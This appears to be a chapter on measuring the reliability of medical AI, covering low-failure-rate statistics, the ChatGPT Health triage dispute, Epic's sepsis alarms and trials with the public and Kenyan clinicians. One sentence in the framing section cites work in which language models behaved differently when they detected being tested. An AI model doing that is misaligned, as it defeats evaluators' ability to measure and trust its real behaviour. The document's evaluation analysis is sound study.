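Recording users' characteristics makes it possible to reweight results, but reweighting can't correct for everything about how the users were chosen. Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, collected over 14,000 questions in Nepali from 9,035 people. Experts judged only 35.1% of the answers to be accurate, adequate and free of other major problems. About a fifth of the participants were community health volunteers, a far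 larger share than in Nepal's population. The researchers recorded each person's age, gender, education and location, so someone could reweight the results to match the country. Reweighting still wouldn't show what people would ask in private, without the staff who recruited them and explained the chatbot. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, so the 35.1% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

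### Why tests can't establish very low failure rates

By the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing. If the hazard rate is constant, then for an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000.

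The observer would therefore need to have already seen a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more. A target on that scale can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system that fails once per billion hours still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft may have many such systems.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and one failure would be too few for a good estimate.

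Other evidence can add confidence, but usually not enough to make up the shortfall. If a developer's last ten products all met such a target, and nothing else is known, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will too. Even this holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones and someone has shown that the old ones met the target.

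The problem is less severe for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a test for the same mission target would take about 16 days if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. They thought such systems were unusual in real-time control. Such systems are more common in AI, since a hospital can test its assistant on a year's worth of cases in far less than a year.

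Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computing had made very extensive simulated tests feasible, and that confidence then depended more on the trustworthiness of the test software and the marking method. Suppose the hospital runs 3 million simulated conversations and its marking program finds no failures. If the program misses one failure in ten at random, the bound on the failure rate rises only from 1 in a million to 1.1 in a million. But if it never detects one type of failure, such as advice that is right for adults and dangerous for babies, the test sets no limit on how often that failure occurs. The simulated patients may also behave differently from real ones.

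How low a failure rate evaluators can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and the two researchers did not propose a fixed limit on what tests can show. For most AI systems, the lowest rate evaluators can establish in practice will be much higher for failures that only an expert or a follow-up call can detect than for those a program can check.

### Counting failures in use

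Actual use can provide far more cases than a test, and those cases come from the people and conditions the estimate is meant to cover. If the hospital's assistant has 500 conversations a day, it will reach 3,000 in six days but take more than 16 years to reach 3 million. A national service with 100,000 conversations a day would reach 3 million in a month.

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of uses or, for the self-driving cars in California, the distance driven. Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements there as Zoox (224 against 58), but Pan and colleagues calculated that Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times Waymo's.

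Databases of AI incidents rarely record how often people used the systems involved. A popular chatbot may have more recorded incidents than an obscure one because it has more users, or because journalists pay more attention to it. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to identify the causes of failures, but don't calculate failure rates from them. They recommend that registries also publish the number of systems in use and the number of hours worked or tool calls made.

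The count of failures can also be too low. If a patient with a heart attack follows the assistant's advice to stay at home, the hospital may never find out. Suppose the hospital learns of 10 missed emergencies in 100,000 conversations, or one in 10,000. If those are only a fifth of the total, the true rate is one in 2,000. The hospital could look for the rest by comparing the assistant's logs with emergency records and by calling a random sample of patients, including those who never complained.

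Failures in use also tend to come in clusters, for example after a faulty update or during a flu outbreak. The usual formula for counts assumes failures are independent, so it understates the uncertainty in the failure rate. For Waymo, the month-to-month variance was about twice what that formula predicts, which makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide.

Updates limit how much evidence the hospital can collect on any one version. If the supplier changes the model every month, the hospital will have about 15,000 conversations with each version. Even if no failures occur and the hospital would have detected any that did, it can show only that the failure rate is below about one in 5,000. To claim a lower rate, it would have to include conversations with earlier versions and give evidence that the updates had not made the assistant worse.

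## How test format and deployment conditions change measured performance

An AI system's measured failure rate can change even when nobody has updated the system. Evaluators may ask for answers in a different form, or an operator may start using the system with different patients or worse equipment. The effect of the answer's form is the main issue in a dispute about ChatGPT Health, a service OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026 to answer the public's health questions.

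### The ChatGPT Health study

Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing how well it judged urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

For the main test, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with measurements such as blood results and one with only symptoms and history. They ran each of the resulting 60 short case descriptions in 16 variants. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the message mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether it included a remark that could sway the judgment, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

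Every message included instructions for ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency room now. ChatGPT Health was also instructed to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

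D was the only acceptable answer for four of the 60 vignettes. Those four described two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Vignette | Under-triaged responses out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |

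The overall figure of 51.6% represents 33 errors in 64 responses, and 28 of those errors concern the asthma patient. A peer reviewer pointed out that the variants hardly affected the answers, so the team had not really tested the system 960 times. If each vignette is treated as a user with 16 queries, the correlation between results is about 0.6. By the formula for repeated queries from the same user, the 64 responses then carry about as much information as six independent ones.

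After a reviewer also questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses to these cases. Including them with the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% estimates how often the service misses emergencies in actual use, because the team did not choose the six conditions to match the emergencies that people ask it about.

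### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the reference version of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man and the message includes no remark that might sway the answer and mentions no obstacle to care.

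The study varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer. For one wording, a language model rewrote each vignette the way a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight of them replaced. When the models answered in free text, two language-model judges converted each answer into a multiple-choice letter.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
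|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Across formats, overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but under-triage on the emergencies varied threefold, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the format hardly mattered.

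Much of the difference came from conditional advice in the free-text answers. When the ketoacidosis case was written in a patient's words, without measurements, the models typically said it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often marked this answer as C. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

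The judges gave a C to every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the patient wording. The scale has no letter for "today", so they had to put advice to seek care that day in the same category as advice to book an appointment for the day after tomorrow.

The experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't show whether the models' advice changed between formats or only the scoring did. The researchers acknowledge this, though they come close to saying that only the scoring changed. The models produced a new answer in each format, so having to choose a letter may have changed what a model recommended as well as how the researchers scored it. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same answers in several ways.

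Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also cause failures. In an earlier experiment, the same team ran its own asthma case 25 times in each format. When required to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 runs, GPT-5.2 in four and Gemini 3 Flash in six. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were correct in all 25 runs in both formats. The team first concluded from this work that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but withdrew that general claim after the results of the larger experiment pointed the other way.

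Test format seems to affect a model's choice of answer more than its reading of the case. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models on the same 60 cases. With patient wording, free text raised one model's accuracy by 17 points and lowered another's by 10. It lowered the third's by 7, which could be chance. In all three, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal activity while it processed the case whether the patient needed emergency care, in either format. When the model chose a letter, that information was weaker, and the internal features associated with medicine were inactive. There may be differences that the researchers didn't measure, and larger models may work differently.

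The direction of the effect depends on the model and the case, so evaluators can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment to the score. They need to test the format people will use. A test that makes the model choose one triage level suits the hospital's front-desk assistant, but not the version for patients at home, who get advice in sentences and can reply.

None of the four formats allowed a reply to the model. When the prompt used a patient's wording and the model answered in free text, 60% of responses made going to the emergency department depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's answers in advance so that the model can ask for what it needs before evaluators score its advice. They consider this the most important missing experiment, and their own work doesn't include it either.

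### What remains of the original finding

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work. Their results show that leading models do not consistently produce a rate of about 50% on these cases. The results do not show that ChatGPT Health would have done better in another format.

The re-examination argues that its 17% is most fairly compared with ChatGPT Health's result on the same reference versions, where it under-triaged one case out of four. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it was. For the asthma patient without measurements, ChatGPT Health chose D in only one of the 16 variants, the reference version. Across all the variants, it under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses, and the re-examination gives no reason to doubt that count.

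It is less certain that those 28 responses were mistakes. In the version with measurements, the patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this a sign of approaching respiratory failure, and the three physicians who set the answer key agreed closely across the vignettes. The physician who audited the re-examination did not think D was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. The judgment of three physicians working from published guidelines is better evidence than that of one auditor, but the disagreement matters a great deal because this one patient accounts for 85% of the errors.

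Other results in the original study don't depend on the asthma case. ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home. The rate was 34% when the message included measurements and 95% when it did not. In borderline cases, adding a remark that could sway the judgment increased the share of shifted answers from 3% to 13%.

The researchers also counted how often a banner with a suicide helpline appeared. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no measurements and in none when measurements were included. For another patient, including measurements raised the count from 7 to 16. The choice of letters and the judges' marking can't explain these differences, because the researchers only had to note whether the banner appeared.

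OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the test format, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold".

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai had answered a similar objection during peer review, before the re-examination. They said they had required a letter answer to make the results reproducible and limit subjective interpretation, and confirmed that they had not tried any other wording. They accepted that open-ended answers might contain more hedging, but argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound because real patients would give less complete information than the vignettes did.

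The re-examination only partly supports that argument. When the system had to answer with a letter, patient wording made little difference to under-triage of emergencies (21% against 17%), and overall accuracy was slightly higher with patient wording. But the rewrites kept every fact, so they didn't test what happens when patients leave facts out. Only trials with real users can show how much people omit and what they do with the advice.

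### Different patients and hospitals

The people whose cases a system handles in actual use often differ from those in the test. A well-documented example is a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Epic, a company that sells software for electronic patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

An independent evaluation in 2021 found that Epic's sepsis prediction model performed much worse than Epic had reported. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Its discrimination, the probability that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without, was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports values from 0.47 to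 0.83 in evaluations at other hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that each customer can train further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. All four had trained it on local data first. For each one, the researchers found the score at which the program would detect 60% of sepsis cases:

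| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Discrimination | Score that detects 60% | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's alarm setting could get very different results. With the alarm set at 14, the program missed 40% of cases at Michigan, and it would have missed more at Emory's setting of 37. Emory's staff would have had more false alarms if they had used Michigan's setting.

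MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If a program detects a share s of sepsis cases and gives false alarms for a share f of other patients, and a share π of all patients have sepsis, the share of alarms that are correct is sπ/(sπ + f(1 − π)). At MetroHealth, s was 0.60 and f was about 0.04. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, with s and f unchanged, about half of its alarms would have been correct instead of a fifth.

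The differences in discrimination may also come partly from the patients. Half of the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, while the typical visit in Michigan or Oregon lasted about a day. A program can probably tell a patient with sepsis from someone with a sprained wrist more easily than from a seriously ill patient without sepsis. It would then score higher at a hospital with many minor cases, even if it were no better at spotting sepsis among the sickest patients there.

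The new version still did better than the old one in all four health systems, on every measure and at every alarm setting. Epic's own discrimination figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were also close to what the researchers found, which was an improvement on Epic's earlier record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools had generally scored lower in independent evaluations than in the company's own, and that their scores varied widely.

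Measured performance also depends on what counts as one use of the system. The sepsis program calculates a new score every 15 minutes. At Emory, 25% of alarms were correct when the researchers counted only the first alarm of each visit and accepted sepsis at any later point during the visit. When they counted every high score and required sepsis to follow within four hours, 4% were correct. Both figures are right, but 4% is closer to what a nurse who sees every high score will experience, unless the hospital silences repeated alarms.

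### Equipment and workflow

A system can also receive worse inputs in use than it did in testing. Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had performed well against specialists on stored photographs. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there often had to take the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

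The program rejected eye photographs that weren't clear enough to assess, a sensible precaution against wrong diagnoses. In the clinics, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Accuracy figures that cover only the accepted images don't count these rejections. If such a program is right about 95% of the images it accepts and rejects 21%, it gives a correct result for only 75% of all images. Patients whose images are rejected may have to travel to a specialist although nothing is wrong with their eyes.

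The measured performance of Epic's sepsis program similarly depends on how quickly a hospital gets its blood results. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available yet. This excluded patients who already had sepsis by then, who made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. The program detected 60% of the remaining cases in both places, or 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% in Michigan. A hospital might raise its figure by getting blood counts faster, without changing the program. Staff may have recognised many of the excluded patients anyway, since they were already ill when they arrived.

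A specification should state what happens when an input is late, missing or unusable, and evaluators should count those cases in the results. If evaluators leave them out, a system can appear most reliable in the places where it works least often.

### Drift

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the conditions of use after a system enters service. The system stays the same, but new diseases or treatments may appear, or staff may start to record information differently.

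*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports how often the first version of Epic's sepsis program raised an alarm. As the first COVID-19 patients arrived, alarms rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alarm each day more than doubled, from 9% to 21%. These counts alone don't show that the program had become less accurate, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But hospitals that had planned their staffing around the old number suddenly had many more alarms to check.

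The share of correct alarms can fall when sepsis becomes less common, even if the program distinguishes patients with sepsis from others as well as before. In Oregon, the second version detected 60% of sepsis cases and gave false alarms for 12% of other patients. If sepsis there became half as common, the share of correct alarms would drop from about 25% to 14%, and staff who were used to the old rate would need to trust the alarms less. A hospital can watch for this change by tracking how common sepsis is as well as how often the alarm sounds. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis remained about as common as before in all four health systems.

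### Updates

An update changes the system, though the conditions of use may stay the same. The operator may not know about the update if the supplier keeps the old name.

A test's content can make a change in a model's usual guess look like a change in its ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) originally reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that weren't, they found that the March version tended to call every number prime and the June version tended to call none prime. There was little sign that either version could do the task. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both versions would have scored about 50%, which would have hidden the change.

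Updates also complicate the ChatGPT Health results. Users couldn't choose the model version, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Some of the difference between 52% and 0% could therefore be due to an update rather than the type of emergency.

OpenAI has since replaced the model for free ChatGPT users twice, in March and May. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the share of health answers in which its monitors flagged a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The figure covers ChatGPT in general and doesn't directly measure triage, but it is a reason to think the January results are out of date.

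In a more recent test on breathing problems, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 doesn't measure how much ChatGPT has improved since January. Rerunning the original vignettes in several formats would measure that. The Mount Sinai team plans to evaluate updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

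Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when an unforeseen change alters a high-risk system's purpose or affects its compliance. Many smaller changes, such as retraining within the limits of the original assessment, do not require one but can still change what users should expect. Announcing every change would overwhelm busy clinicians, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose that operators set thresholds in advance and tell users only when a change exceeds them. For example, a hospital could tell its nurses if an update changed the share of emergencies the system misses by more than half a percentage point, provided that it reran the same test after each update.

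### Framing and test recognition

The way a task is framed can also change a model's behaviour. In a further test with a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues began the patient-worded messages with an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the highest figures in the study. The researchers also cite earlier work in which language models changed their behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. Evaluators who match the patients, the equipment and the version may therefore still measure behaviour that differs from what the model does in ordinary use.

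## Medical decision support with the public and with clinicians

The hospital's triage assistant has two groups of users, patients at home and nurses at the front desk. Researchers have tested medical AI tools with similar groups, and three of their studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Members of the British public did no better with it than with their usual sources of information. Clinicians in Kenya kept better records and wrote better treatment plans with it, but researchers are still uncertain whether more of their patients recovered.

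### A trial with the British public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, choosing from five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers accepted a participant's conditions if at least one was on the doctors' list.

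The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. They collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
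|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

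On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario, but about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The rate fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so at most about half of the conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition led to an answer that included one.

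To find out why the models did worse in conversation, the researchers read 30 of the transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. The model could have asked the first person how quickly the headache came on.

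Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

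People using a chatbot named a relevant condition significantly less often than the control group, which did so in 47% of cases without one, according to Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. About 43% of participants chose the right level of care, with no significant difference between the groups. The models alone averaged 56.3% on level of care, about 13 points higher than the people using them, compared with a gap of about 60 points for naming a condition. Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety, because someone who goes to the emergency department without knowing what is wrong will still see a doctor. But both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

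### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models on exam questions because they are cheap and easy to mark. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. The models scored higher on these questions than their users did on the matching scenarios in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the exam to predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

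Simulated patients scored well above real people on both questions, even though conversations with them seem to resemble actual use. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who described a scenario's symptoms to one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

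The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. An evaluator who relied on them would conclude that a chatbot works either for everyone with a given complaint or for nobody.

The simulation poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on level of care, real people scored only two or three points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough but precise enough to rule out a one-to-one relationship.

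A newer model might imitate patients better, especially one trained on real patients' messages. Evaluators would still need to compare it with real people on the same task before relying on its scores. Simulated patients are more useful for finding faults, since an assistant that fails with a clear and cooperative patient will probably fail with a confused one.

### Newer models and vague complaints

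The British trial has clear limits. The participants weren't ill, so they had to find the relevant symptoms in a written description. A real patient feels the symptoms but may be too frightened or unwell to type much. All the scenarios involved common conditions, and the three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users will benefit.

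A larger trial won't settle this for current models, because it finished in July 2025 and any models it used are at least 17 months old. Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered the trial as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, and it enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI with ordinary internet searches.

More recent tests without members of the public suggest that getting the necessary information from a patient is still a problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between a patient's vague or misleading complaint and a problem that a clinician can work on. Most tests start after someone has closed this gap by writing a clear case description. The vignettes in the ChatGPT Health dispute, for example, already contained the facts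 that pointed to ketoacidosis.

Hua and colleagues wrote four scripts in which the important facts come out gradually. In one, the patient first complains of vomiting and suggests food poisoning. In later messages, the patient mentions taking insulin, skipping an injection and breathing strangely, which together suggest ketoacidosis. The patient also plans to go to sleep. In July 2026, the researchers ran each script once with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

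In nine of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply included self-care advice, before the patient had answered any questions. In the other three, which used the script that began with chest pain, the models started with emergency warning signs and questions. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models identified the danger and recommended more urgent care. A test that presented the whole case at once would have shown that the models could identify the danger, but not whether they would prompt the patient for the missing facts.

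The researchers then added a general instruction to ask about urgency before giving advice, and none of the 12 first replies contained premature advice. But in a fixed script the patient reveals the facts whatever the model asks, so the researchers tested the models' questions by having another model play the patient. The simulated patient gave medical information only in response to a question, until the point when it was due to mention skipping insulin anyway. Before that point, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. The instruction delayed the advice but did not get the models to ask the most important question.

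The models did better with a patient who had a sore calf. A recent long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot, came up in all six conversations.

This study shows that a kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. The researchers wrote only four scripts and scored the results themselves. They had no human comparison, so a nurse on a telephone line might have missed the diabetes too. Early advice on self-care also isn't always harmful. Using a simulated patient has the weakness that Bean and colleagues identified, although this patient was willing to answer every question, which should have made the task easier.

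Models also fail to ask for information when no patient is involved. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 complex blood cancer cases in which the models had to request each test result or piece of medical history. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they needed genetic results to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation of 0.69), though this could be partly because stronger models are better at both requesting information and interpreting it.

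Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the 3/n rule, no stops in 98 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The study also tested the chatbot with a physician watching, which most people at home don't have.

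### An automatic check in Kenyan clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review the patient's record whenever the clinician finishes a section, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can keep their original decision. They don't have to ask the tool a question, so information is less likely to be lost than when a patient types in symptoms.

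Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians in early 2025, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians read the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated each part of the record from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. During the seven-week main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

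Two physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error. Their agreement was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If such disagreements are random, they make a real difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record. The tool prompts clinicians to fill in missing details, so it may have improved their notes more than their care. Records with errors in the patient's history fell by 32%, the largest drop for any kind of error, which would fit this explanation. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

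The effect seemed to depend on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts but did not display them. The uncertainty ranges for treatment errors in the two periods overlap, so coaching may have made less difference than it appears.

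### Why the trial's raw and adjusted results differ

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of the tool began at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients, whom 103 clinical officers treated with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and adverse events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool.

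Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

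The paper doesn't explain why the two results point in opposite directions, but the likely reason is that the clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to each group. The researchers randomised clinicians without balancing the groups within each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 with it and 585 without. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients were in the tool group, the raw figure would be higher for that group even if the tool helped. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

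| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic Y | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because a larger share of its patients go to Clinic X, where failures are more common. The adjusted analysis largely avoids this problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. A busy clinician with unusually many failures could also have contributed to the reversal, and the adjusted analysis gives that clinician less weight than the raw count does.

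The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but it is imprecise. The individual estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

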